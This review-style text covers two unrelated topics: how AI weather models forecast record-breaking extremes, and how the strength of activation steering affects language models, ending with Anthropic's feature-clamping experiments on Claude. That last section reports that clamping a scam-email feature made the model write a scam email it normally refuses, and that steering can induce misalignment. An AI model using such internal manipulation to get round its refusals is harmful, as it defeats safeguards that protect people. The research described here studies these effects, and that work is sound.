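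*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that HRES does well on records because a single run isn't pulled towards the mean. The paper compares HRES with ECMWF's ensemble, a set of 50 runs from slightly different starting states. On record days, HRES was above the ensemble's mean more than 80% of the time. If HRES differed from that mean only by chance, the figure would be about 50%, so the paper's explanation seems incomplete.

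To check for the selection problem, Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with the operational version of GraphCast on cases where both forecasts exceeded the old record, regardless of the weather that followed. Choosing cases by the forecast avoids the selection effect, and HRES still had the smaller error, though on far fewer cases. HRES also did better on measures that count false alarms. Therefore, either HRES is better at forecasting these events, or something other than the selection effect explains its higher ranking.

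### Two versions of the truth

Not every grid cell has a thermometer, so forecasters check their models against a reconstruction of the weather, such as ERA5 or HRES-fc0. HRES-fc0 is the starting state of each HRES forecast. ECMWF produces it with a newer model than ERA5's, at a resolution of about 9 km instead of 31 km. On the coarser grid, ERA5 has 7,754 heat records for 2020 and HRES-fc0 has 4,102, but only 2,548 are in both.

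In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues checked the networks against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0, following the usual practice of checking each system against its own dataset. Van Velthoven and colleagues checked every system against both. The table gives the typical (root mean square) error of forecasts two days ahead, always for the same cases, those that are records in ERA5.

| Forecast | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against HRES-fc0 | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against HRES-fc0 |
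|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For record heat, the ranking of HRES and GraphCast depends entirely on the dataset they are scored against. The same reversal occurs over all the weather of the year, where HRES has an error of 1.60 °C and GraphCast 0.98 °C against ERA5, but 0.96 °C and 1.36 °C against HRES-fc0. These comparisons mostly measure how the two datasets differ, and are weak evidence about records in particular. When each system is scored against its own dataset, HRES appears far ahead of GraphCast on records, with an error of 0.87 °C compared with 1.42 °C.

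The original result still has support, however. Zhang and colleagues also tested the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather on records in HRES-fc0, using HRES-fc0 as the truth for every system, and HRES again did better. The operational GraphCast had been further trained on HRES-fc0, so the comparison was reasonably fair. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested only versions that start from ERA5, so their results don't address this comparison.

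For wind, HRES had the smallest error on observed records, whichever dataset defined the records and whichever served as the truth. Part of this advantage arises because HRES forecasts strong winds more often. Two days ahead, HRES forecast 4,438 wind records and the networks each forecast between 1,096 and 1,344, while ERA5 contained 2,676. Measured against ERA5, HRES correctly forecast 43% of the wind records and the networks 22% to 24%, but only a quarter of the records that HRES forecast were real, compared with half or more for the networks. The error on observed records does not include those false alarms. When HRES and a network both forecast a wind record, the network had the smaller error against ERA5, but the results against HRES-fc0 were mixed.

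At longer lead times, FuXi almost stopped forecasting records. Its count for wind fell from 1,096 at two days to 38 at ten, and its count for heat from 4,616 to 1,158. This resembles the drift towards a constant in the last section, but a mean forecast should become milder as the weather becomes harder to predict. (GraphCast's count of cold records doubled over the same range, so not every network behaves like this.)

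### Scoring a probability

Forecasters can avoid much of this difficulty by giving probabilities. If 20 of an ensemble's 50 members exceed the old record, the forecast probability of a new record is 40%, even though the ensemble's mean may be well below the old one. Several recent networks produce such ensembles. Zhang and colleagues did not test these networks, but expected them to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same history.

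Probability forecasts need a proper score, one that gives forecasters their best expected result when they report the true probabilities. An example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Suppose a record falls on one day in a hundred, and one forecaster always gives it a 1% chance while another always gives it 50%. Over all days, the first forecaster does better, with an average score of 0.0099 against 0.25. On the record days alone, the second does better, with 0.25 against 0.98. Scoring only the record days ignores false alarms, so the best strategy would be to predict a record every day.

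To judge the size of an extreme as well as its occurrence, Van Velthoven and colleagues use a threshold-weighted score:

S = ∫_u^∞ [F(z) − 1{x ≤ z}]² dz

Here u is the old record, F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be at most z, and 1{x ≤ z} is 1 if the actual value x is at most z and 0 otherwise. Without the threshold, the integral runs over all values and gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a standard measure of a whole forecast distribution.

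In their illustration, the old record is 40 °C and the forecast is a bell curve centred on 41 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C. If the temperature reaches 43 °C, the score is 1.45, because the forecast gave too little probability to temperatures that high. If it reaches only 38 °C, the score is 0.60, because the forecast gave an 84% chance to a record that did not occur. A forecast centred on 38 °C would have scored almost zero in that case. Averaging the score over every place and time counts both kinds of mistake.

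Scores of this kind can also show whether a deterministic forecast contains useful information that is not apparent from its raw values. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), by Biegert and colleagues, uses the same statistical method to recalibrate each deterministic forecast before scoring it. Van Velthoven and colleagues report that the networks' forecasts often contained more information about extremes than those of HRES. The recalibration uses the best fit to the test data themselves, so a forecaster might not achieve the same gain in practice.

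### Heat, cold and wind records in 2022

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four networks that produce ensembles: ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. They compared these with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, IFS-ENS, on land temperatures and winds in 2022. They took the old records from monthly extremes in ERA5 from 1979 to 2021. The depth of a new record is its margin over the old one, measured in standard deviations of that month's extremes across years. If July's highest temperature has a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, a record at depth 2 beats the old one by 3 °C.

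In two-day heat forecasts, the networks' threshold-weighted scores were 18% to 34% better than those of IFS-ENS when the threshold was the old record, and 55% to 62% better when it was at depth 2. In ten-day forecasts, they were 2% to 10% better at the old record and 26% to 46% better at depth 2. The advantage grew at depth 2, whereas a ceiling on the networks' forecasts would be expected to shrink it.

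But most of the advantage for heat comes from days without a record. Two days ahead, IFS-ENS's probabilities for heat records deeper than 2 added up to 8.3 times the number that occurred. When these deep records did occur, ArchesWeatherGen, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini scored worse than IFS-ENS, and U-Cast did about as well. There were only 28 such cases, each one grid cell at one time, and some probably belong to the same heatwave. Skill at avoiding false alarms is poor evidence that a network can predict unprecedented heat when it occurs. IFS-ENS may also be at a disadvantage because ERA5, which defines the records, has a slightly different climate. With HRES-fc0 as the truth, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini were mostly worse than IFS-ENS at the old record but mostly better at greater depths.

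Cold records are better evidence that the networks can forecast values beyond those in their training history. In forecasts made two days ahead, all four networks did better than IFS-ENS on the 203 cases at depth 2 that occurred. WeatherNext 2's average score on these cases was 0.38, about half of IFS-ENS's 0.74.

The networks' advantage over IFS-ENS shrinks for wind. In two-day forecasts at the old record, three of the networks were 16% to 19% better than IFS-ENS, while GenCast-mini was 29% worse. In ten-day forecasts at depth 2, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were also worse than IFS-ENS, by about 5%. Only ArchesWeatherGen outperformed IFS-ENS at every depth and lead time.

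Wessel and colleagues studied forecasts of heat in the same year on a finer grid, up to five days ahead. They tested WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast, using HRES-fc0 as the ground truth. Three days ahead, the networks' Brier scores for records were 24% and 21% better than those of the ECMWF ensemble. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the ECMWF ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast.

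A statistical correction fitted to the ECMWF ensemble's forecasts from 2018 and 2019 reduced the share of records the ensemble missed to between 9% and 16%. Many of its misses were therefore due to bias and too narrow a spread, which forecasters can correct afterwards. But the ensemble's Brier score for records improved by only 14%, so the networks still scored better.

With ERA5 as the truth, the result was less clear, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some lead times. Wessel and colleagues therefore tested the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 was 10% better than the ECMWF ensemble at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours, and GenCast was 7% and 16% better. This check isn't wholly independent, because both reconstructions draw on station data, but no network had trained on the stations directly. About half of the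 station records were still hotter than every member of either network's ensemble, compared with 62% to 63% for ECMWF's.

For heat, the general claim that networks fail beyond the historical record no longer holds. Wessel and colleagues say the networks may still have limits in extrapolation, but any such limits did not make their probabilities worse than those of the physics-based ensemble. Both studies cover a single year, and ECMWF has since increased the resolution of its ensemble.

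### Tropical cyclones and unseen storms

The claim that networks underestimate strong winds is better supported. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard et al., 2026) examined ensemble forecasts of 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. For the 2025 storms, it tested GenCast and FGN, the network behind WeatherNext 2. Among the 41 storms with enough data to compare, FGN gave the storm's actual positions a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did for about 90%, and GenCast did so for 78%. It also placed the strongest winds more accurately. But both networks underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of HRES-fc0.

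This weakness may come from the training data rather than a failure to extrapolate. ERA5 itself underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, so a network can learn storms that are too weak. FGN and GenCast were later trained on HRES-fc0, which has stronger storms, yet the intensities they predict are still closer to those in ERA5. The storms are otherwise realistic, so this is a gradual error in strength rather than a qualitative breakdown. Low pressure goes with high wind almost as closely as in HRES-fc0, with rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84 compared with −0.88.

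For individual events too, neural networks often predict the location well but underestimate the strength. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes the cold front of December 2022 over the US High Plains, where the temperature fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, networks predicted the front's timing and location better than operational physics-based models, but didn't reproduce its sharp edge. For the record rainfall in Henan, China, in July 2021, GraphCast located the rain better than HRES but predicted too little of it.

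None of these tests controls what is in a network's training data. A record in one place may be ordinary weather in another, and a global network is trained on both. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. They trained a network called FourCastNet without strong tropical cyclones and then tested it on Category 5 storms, the most intense class. Messori and colleagues report that it predicted them poorly. According to Zhang and colleagues, FourCastNet does much better on such storms when its training data include them. The selection effect can't easily account for that difference, because it applies to both versions of the network.

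A second study by Sun and colleagues (2026) looked at the rain that flooded Dubai in 2024, which was about twice the highest amount in the training data for that region. GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's own network, forecast it up to eight days ahead. Sun and colleagues attribute this to similar weather systems in other regions of the training data, and call this transfer between regions "translocation". FourCastNet, by contrast, failed on storms when its training data contained no comparable storms from any region.

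The best-supported claim is therefore that AI weather models break down on record-breaking events because they lack training examples, and the size of the values matters less. The evidence comes mainly from one older, deterministic network. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, still list gray swans among the failures of AI weather models, and Messori and colleagues still rank physics-based models ahead on records. Their review covers only peer-reviewed work, so it leaves out the preprints of October 2026, and only a handful of its 73 studies deal with records. Wessel and colleagues recommend more experiments that remove extreme events from the training data. Repeating the cyclone experiment with a probabilistic network would test whether the failure is specific to FourCastNet or a general problem with learning from past weather.

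## Language models steered too strongly

Activation steering means adding a fixed vector to a language model's residual stream while it processes text, for example to make its answers more cheerful or to make it refuse dangerous requests. The person steering the model chooses the vector's length, and so controls how far the activations go beyond their training range. A short vector has little effect, and a longer one produces the intended behavior. If the vector is much longer, the model starts to repeat words or produce strings of punctuation, and at even greater lengths its output no longer depends on the prompt.

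*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses how these effects depend on the size of the added vector. The paper proves three theorems about a simplified language model and one about real transformers at very large steering strengths, then compares the results with the behaviour of eleven language models.

### Building a steering vector

Their method, called difference of means, starts with two sets of texts. One set expresses a target concept, such as joy, and the other does not. The experimenter runs every text through the model, records the residual stream after one chosen block, and averages it over the tokens of each text and then over each set. If μ₊ is the average for the joyful texts and μ₋ the average for the others, the steering vector is

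v = μ₊ − μ₋

Anything the two sets have in common, such as being in English, mostly cancels out. When the model later processes a new prompt, the experimenter replaces the residual stream h at that block with

h + αv

where α is the steering strength. At α = 1, the stream moves by the distance between the two averages, and a negative α moves it away from the concept. For example, if μ₊ = (5, 2) and μ₋ = (1, 2), then v = (4, 0), and an activation of (2, 3) becomes (6, 3) at α = 1 and (42, 3) at α = 10.

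Taimeskhanov and colleagues used 500 texts per set, each 300 tokens long. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, wrote the positive texts, under instructions to write as if it were the concept. The negative texts either expressed the opposite concept or came from the model under test, which generated them from an empty prompt. Vectors made from only ten texts per set also worked. In most experiments the authors added v at every token of the prompt. (A related method, clamping, holds one internal feature at a chosen value instead.)

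### How token probabilities change

The simplified model has no attention or blocks. Each context (the text so far) has its own vector, which training can set freely, and a single matrix turns that vector into logits. Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume that this model has learned the next-token frequencies of its training data exactly. They also assume that each concept is a separate set of tokens and that a context contains tokens from only one concept. They acknowledge that real text isn't like this, but the assumptions let them calculate the effect of α exactly.

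The logits are linear in the context's vector, so adding αv to the vector adds α times the difference between the average logits of the two sets. Each logit equals the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant that is the same for every token, and softmax ignores that constant. The steered probability of a token z is therefore

p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) exp(αM(z′))

Here p(z) is the probability without steering, and the sum runs over all tokens z′. M(z), which the paper calls the log-odds, is the average of log p(z) over the positive contexts minus its average over the negative ones. M(z) is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for all others.

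Suppose the target concept is joy, and the next token can only be "ecstatic", "happy" or "tired", with probabilities of 0.01, 0.29 and 0.70 and log-odds of 2, 1 and −1.

| Strength α | "ecstatic" (M = 2) | "happy" (M = 1) | "tired" (M = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.35 | below 0.001 |
| 6 | 0.93 | 0.07 | below 0.001 |

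"Happy" rises from 0.29 to 0.77 and then falls to 0.07, although it is a joyful word and the steering is towards joy. The reason is that the probability of a token changes with α at the rate

p_α(z) · (M(z) − A_α)

where A_α is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their steered probabilities. A token becomes more likely as long as its own M is above this average. The average starts at −0.39 in the example and rises steadily with α, because steering shifts probability to tokens with higher M. It reaches 1 at α = 1.65, where "happy" peaks at 0.79. It never exceeds 2, so "ecstatic" keeps rising.

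The first theorem states that every token except those with the highest or lowest M follows such a rise and fall, and that tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer a useful range of α in which the model favours words of the concept but still has several to choose from. Each peak's position depends on the starting probabilities, so this range differs between prompts.

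According to the second theorem, the total probability of the target concept always rises with α, along a roughly S-shaped curve. In the example, the combined probability of "ecstatic" and "happy" rises from 0.30 to 0.77 at α = 1 and 0.97 at α = 2, and it keeps rising while "happy" disappears. A test that only checks whether the text expresses joy will therefore not detect that the model has been reduced to a single word.

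The theorem also shows that a concept whose tokens all have lower M than every other token becomes steadily less likely. For a concept that contains neither the highest nor the lowest M, the paper's prose describes the probability as returning to its unsteered value at large strengths, but the limit in the theorem is zero. The formula for p_α supports the theorem. If we add a fourth token with M = 0 to the example, its p·exp(αM) stays the same at every strength, while the sum over all tokens grows without limit as α becomes large in either direction. The token's share of the sum therefore tends to zero.

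### The cost in cross-entropy

The third theorem is about the damage to the model's predictions in general, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure by cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the tokens that actually come next. For a single context, the formula for p_α gives an increase of

ΔCE(α) = log Σ p(z) exp(αM(z)) − α Σ p(z)M(z)

The slope of this function is A_α − A₀, the amount by which steering has raised the average log-odds. At α = 0 the slope is zero. The second derivative there is the variance of M under the unsteered probabilities, so for small α

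ΔCE(α) ≈ ½ Var(M) α²

The theorem averages this over all contexts. A small amount of steering therefore does little harm, and doubling it quadruples the harm. In the example, the variance is 0.88, so the approximation is 0.44α². At α = 0.1 it gives 0.0044, close to the true value of 0.0045. At α = 6 it gives 15.8, but the true value is only 9.8, because the slope can't exceed 2.39 (the highest M minus A₀), so the curve straightens out.

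Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily makes a model worse overall, but this assumes that the unsteered model is already optimal for the text it is tested on. If it isn't, the slope of the cross-entropy at α = 0 can be nonzero, because it equals the average of M under the model's probabilities minus its average under the true ones. If the true probabilities in the example are 0.02, 0.38 and 0.60, the model underestimates the joyful words. The slope is then −0.21, and steering towards joy lowers the cross-entropy until α reaches about 0.22. Similarly, steering a general model towards medical language could improve its predictions of medical text, even if it worsens its predictions of ordinary web pages.

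The approximation gives the same value for α and −α, but the full formula doesn't. In the example, the full formula gives 1.80 for steering towards joy at α = 2 and 0.87 for steering away from it at α = −2. The model already gives most of its probability to "tired", so pushing it further in that direction changes the probabilities less.

*Steering at the Source* (2026) found a similar asymmetry when steering Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from character traits. Coherence collapsed at lower strengths, and more steeply, when steering amplified a trait than when it suppressed one. The formula would predict this if the unsteered models rarely show the traits, though other explanations are possible.

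### When the prompt stops mattering

In the simplified model, the gaps between logits grow in proportion to α, so all the probability eventually goes to the tokens with the highest M. A ReLU classifier's confidence approaches 100% on very large inputs for the same reason. A real transformer behaves differently because it has normalisation layers.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the residual stream after the last block as

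h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is the sum of everything that the later blocks add. Each of these blocks normalises its input, so its output stays below a fixed limit however large α is, and so does R(α). Only αv keeps growing, and in the limit the final normalisation leaves only the direction of v. The logits therefore tend to

W · norm(v)

where norm is the final normalisation and W is the unembedding matrix, which converts the stream into logits. For large negative α, −v takes the place of v. The prompt affects only h and R(α), so it has no influence on the limit.

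In this example, v = (1, 0), and two prompts give h the values (3, −1) and (−1, 3). The table shows the stream after RMSNorm, with all gains equal to 1 and R(α) left out for simplicity.

| Strength α | From h = (3, −1) | From h = (−1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.342, −0.447) | (−0.447, 1.342) |
| 10 | (1.410, −0.108) | (1.342, 0.447) |
| 100 | (1.414, −0.014) | (1.414, 0.043) |
| 1,000 | (1.414, −0.001) | (1.414, 0.004) |

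Both rows of numbers approach (1.414, 0), and the prompt's remaining effect shrinks in proportion to 1/α. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, whose logits are the first entry, the second entry and minus the first entry. Without steering, their probabilities are 0.81, 0.14 and 0.06 for the first prompt and 0.11, 0.63 and 0.26 for the second. At very large α, they are 0.77, 0.19 and 0.05 for both prompts. Unlike the simplified model, the transformer does not put all the probability on one token, because normalisation keeps the logits finite. If steering continues at every step, the tokens already written also stop affecting the output, and the model draws each new token from the same distribution.

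A language model steered too strongly breaks down and settles on a fixed output distribution, so its cross-entropy on any given text levels off. In the simplified model, cross-entropy would keep rising linearly.

The proof requires a non-zero vector v at every steered position. With LayerNorm, the entries of v also cannot all be equal, because LayerNorm subtracts their mean and would reduce such a vector to zero. The proof also assumes that each block normalises a copy of the stream, as in most current language models.

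The limiting distribution can differ greatly from the vector's effect at ordinary strengths. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) trained steering vectors to reproduce the gains of reinforcement learning, then passed each vector directly through RMSNorm and the unembedding matrix, as in the large-α limit. Vectors from the lower and middle layers improved the model the most, although their output distributions were not concentrated on particular tokens. Vectors from layers near the output gave more concentrated distributions but worked less well. A middle-layer vector apparently improves the model through its effect on the later blocks, whose contribution R(α) becomes negligible beside αv at very large strengths.

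### Tests on eleven models

The smallest model was a one-layer transformer with 9 million parameters, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained themselves, and the largest was Qwen 3 8B. The others were three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, two smaller Qwen 3 models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The twelve concepts included traits such as joy, evil and sycophancy, and topics such as mathematics and medicine.

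To test the first theorem, the researchers took the eight most likely next tokens at steering strength α = 200 and traced each one's probability back to α = 0. Most of the probabilities peaked at a lower strength, and a few rose steadily as α increased, as the theorem predicts. When the researchers steered middle or late layers, the tokens usually matched the concept. Steering towards mathematics made "algebra" and "Pythagorean" likely, and steering towards depression made "sadness" and "despair" likely. When they steered early layers, the most likely tokens often had nothing to do with the concept.

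The simplified model predicts the shape of these curves better than it predicts which tokens dominate. It implies that the tokens with the highest log-odds should dominate at large α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found this when they steered the last layer, but generally not when they steered intermediate layers. This makes sense because the simplified model maps the steered vector directly to the logits, which a transformer does only after its last block.

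To measure the probability of a concept, the researchers generated 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every steering strength and asked Gemma 3 12B whether each completion expressed the concept. The curves of probability against strength were mostly S-shaped, as predicted, although in the appendix the researchers describe the prediction as only partially verified, "more often true than false". Early layers gave erratic results, and difficult concepts such as lying gave less regular curves than joy.

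Some of the exceptions arose because, for certain layers and concepts, a full stop or a dash became the most likely token over a range of steering strengths, and the text degenerated. The simplified theory doesn't explain why punctuation became the most likely output in these cases.

Other exceptions came from the judge. When Gemma 3 1B was steered towards evil, the measured presence of evil rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came largely from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly counted as evil. A stricter prompt with examples of near misses removed much of this false peak. Under the original prompt, the judge also had to accept any related word, even in a sentence that made no sense, so a high score does not mean that the text was readable.

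Cross-entropy gave cleaner results. On a million tokens of web text, every model's cross-entropy followed a U-shaped curve around α = 0 and levelled off at large positive and negative strengths. The U shape suggests that these models were close to optimal for ordinary web text, at least along the directions tested. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell as steering towards evil grew stronger.

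The plateau is good evidence for the limit theorem, but it doesn't prove that outputs became independent of the prompt. A model's outputs could converge to a different distribution for each prompt and still have a constant average cross-entropy. Comparing the next-token probabilities for several prompts at the same steering strength would be a more direct test.

### Choices that return to chance

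In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) steered models towards personas such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, then asked whether various statements were things the model would say. The answer that matched the persona was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half. The prompt also contained up to 128 example questions, all with answers that matched the persona.

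Their theory treats the model as holding a degree of belief in the persona. Examples in the prompt act as evidence, and steering changes the prior, meaning the belief before any evidence. The log-odds of a matching answer are then

log(p / (1 − p)) = a·m + b + γN^k

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and a, b, γ and k are constants fitted to the data, with k below 1 because each further example adds less. A straight line in log-odds is an S-shaped curve in probability. The model's behaviour can therefore change abruptly around p = 0.5, even though nothing has broken down.

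On Llama-3.1-8B, the formula predicted held-out results with an average correlation of 0.98. It also predicted how many examples would make the model adopt the persona at a given steering strength, with a correlation of 0.97. But the S-shaped response held only for strengths between −3 and 3 for the psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones. Bigelow and colleagues tested strengths up to 10 in each direction and found that, beyond a threshold that differed between personas, the probability of a matching answer moved towards 0.5, even with very long prompts full of examples.

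The test is balanced, so "Yes" matches the persona on half of the questions and "No" matches it on the other half. If a model answers "Yes" with the same probability q to every question, it matches the persona with probability q on the first half and 1 − q on the second, which averages to 0.5 for any q. The return to chance is therefore what the limit theorem predicts for a model whose answers no longer depend on the question, whether it is indifferent between "Yes" and "No" or always answers "Yes".

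The test also shows why a useful effect can disappear at large strengths. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, steering adds the same amount to the logit of "Yes" for every prompt. But a persona vector has to favour "Yes" on some questions and "No" on others, so the later blocks have to combine the vector with the question. Once the vector is large enough, normalisation leaves almost nothing of the question to combine it with.

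Bigelow and colleagues offer a compatible explanation, which is that the model represents belief in a persona linearly only within part of its activation space, and strong steering pushes activations outside that part. Their fit used 29 of the 33 steering strengths they tested, apparently omitting the most extreme, so the correlation of 0.98 does not cover behaviour after the breakdown.

### Where coherent text breaks down

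The limit theorem describes the end of a sweep but not the strength at which the text first becomes incoherent, which can be fairly low. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B and had a judge score the coherence of 313 responses at each strength. All 313 passed at α = 1, compared with 63 at α = 3 and 4 at α = 5. The paper does not claim a phase transition, and its five strengths are too few to show whether the change is sudden. Almost none of the responses at α = 1 counted as misaligned. A low misalignment rate at α = 5 would instead reflect incoherence, since a model that produces gibberish can't give harmful advice.

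Experimenters also use very different strengths for different models. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used strengths of 8 to 14 on a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 on a Gemma model. The paper attributes most of the difference to the lengths of the original direction vectors, but its formula rescales each vector to length 1 before multiplying it by the strength. A more likely reason is that Gemma's residual stream vectors are much longer.

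*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) measured strength relative to the mean norm of the activations at the steered layer. It steered a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to acknowledge what a user said without offering feedback. In a small test of 60 items, the model did so on 65% of items without steering, 82% at a strength of 0.5 and 98% at 1.0. At 1.5, fairly close to the most effective strength, its text was no longer coherent.

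*Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) found similar thresholds when steering with single neurons. Text collapsed into repetition or scrambled words when the added vector was 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as the residual stream in Qwen and Llama models, but at only 0.31 times in Gemma. The paper attributes the collapse to the normalised stream pointing along the steering direction whatever the input.

The paper's own geometry suggests that the shrinking of the original residual stream only partly explains the collapse. If the added vector is at right angles to the stream and m times as long, normalisation reduces the original stream to 1/√(1 + m²) of its usual size. For m between 1.4 and 1.7, that is 51% to 58%, so a good deal of information about the prompt remains when the text collapses. Gemma collapses at a lower m, which leaves 96%. The paper relates this low threshold to Gemma's residual stream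 pointing in nearly the same direction for every input. Most of the stream's length then carries no information about the prompt, so an added vector can be short compared with the whole stream but long compared with the part that varies.

*Why Steering Works* (2026) offers a different explanation of the onset. It proposes that the activations produced in training lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface within the much larger space of possible activations. Steering moves an activation in a straight line, which eventually leaves the surface for regions that the later layers have not learned to process. The text can then go wrong while the output still depends on the prompt. This explanation fits the early collapse better than the limit theorem does. However, the paper assumes, rather than derives, that validity falls with distance from the manifold, so it does not predict the strength at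 which a given model will fail. Testing the explanation properly requires comparing steering vectors with random vectors of the same length, to separate the effect of size from that of direction.

Results also differ on how stronger steering affects the target behaviour. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. On average, the expression of a trait rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout and approached zero. The second theorem, by contrast, predicts that the target concept keeps increasing as steering gets stronger. The difference probably comes from how the responses were scored. Bas and Novak's judge, GPT-4.1, rated how well a response displayed the trait, so it would probably give a low score to the word "joy" repeated fifty times. Taimeskhanov and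 colleagues' judge would pass that response because it accepted any related word.

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven kinds of question and avoided some of this ambiguity by scoring the match with the intended kind separately from fluency and format. The match rose with α in all seven cases, while the score for fluency and format fell at large α.

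### Choosing a strength

Most practical methods limit the damage and then look for the strongest effect within that limit. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the model clearly degenerates, for instance because a few tokens receive nearly all the probability or the output stops depending on the prompt. They then choose a strength below that point that expresses the concept most while keeping the rise in cross-entropy under a threshold. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) automates a similar process with a binary search over strengths from 0 to 10. The search moves up if the average coherence is above a target and down otherwise, until the range is narrower than 0.01. It works only if coherence falls steadily as strength increases.

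How damaging steering appears depends on what the experimenter measures. *Steering at the Source* found that declines in knowledge and fluency scores did not predict the loss of coherence, so a model can pass standard benchmarks at a strength that makes its answers incoherent. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured the length of responses as well as their cross-entropy under the unsteered model. When one of its methods steered towards compassion, responses grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at strengths of 4 and above. Length stayed stable when the same method steered towards honesty, so a safe strength for one concept may be too high for another in the same model.

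## Claude models with amplified features and injected concepts

Anthropic has published several experiments in which its researchers increased the activations along a single direction inside a Claude model. The results ranged from no visible effect to the model repeating one word endlessly. In the most recent experiment, the researchers also asked the model whether it could detect a change.

### Features and clamping

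Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, studied Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. They did not build steering vectors from two sets of texts. They trained a second, much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the residual stream halfway through the model. It learns a long list of directions d_i and describes each activation x as a sum of a few of them:

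x = b + Σ f_i(x) d_i + error(x)

Here f_i(x) is the activation of feature i, which is never negative, b is a constant vector, and the error is whatever the directions don't capture. Training penalises both the error and the total feature activation, so nearly all features are zero for any given token. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active at once on average. The autoencoders accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% may remain in the error term.

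Many features correspond to a recognisable concept. One was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on photographs of it. It was also active, but less strongly, on similar bridges and other tourist attractions.

To clamp a feature, Templeton and colleagues set its activation to a fixed value c at every token and leave the rest of the sum alone, including the error. This replaces x by

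x + (c − f_i(x)) d_i

They express c as a multiple of the feature's highest activation in the autoencoder's training data. If that maximum is 5, clamping to 10 times the maximum means c = 50. Clamping then adds 50d_i to a token on which the feature was at 0, and 46d_i to a token on which it was at 4. This removes the difference between the two tokens, which ordinary steering would preserve, so the feature no longer carries any information about the text.

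### From mentioning a bridge to claiming to be one

The table lists some of the effects that Templeton and colleagues report.

| Feature | Clamped to | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants in dialogue | −2 × maximum | The model says it is a person |
| Errors in code | 3 × maximum | It reports an error in correct code |
| Errors in code | −5 × maximum | It ignores a bug and gives the output of the corrected code |
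| Transit infrastructure | 5 × maximum | It mentions a bridge where it otherwise would not |
| Scam emails | 10 × maximum | It writes a scam email that it normally refuses to write |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 × maximum | It claims to be the Golden Gate Bridge |
| Features in general | ±100 × maximum | Typically nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely |

The two bridge results come from different features, so they don't show what happens as one feature is amplified more strongly. *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic's announcement of a public demonstration in 2024, describes a milder effect of the Golden Gate feature itself, in which the model's replies began to focus on the bridge. The model's claim to be the bridge may be a stronger version of the same effect, but showing this would require amplifying one feature by different amounts on the same prompt.

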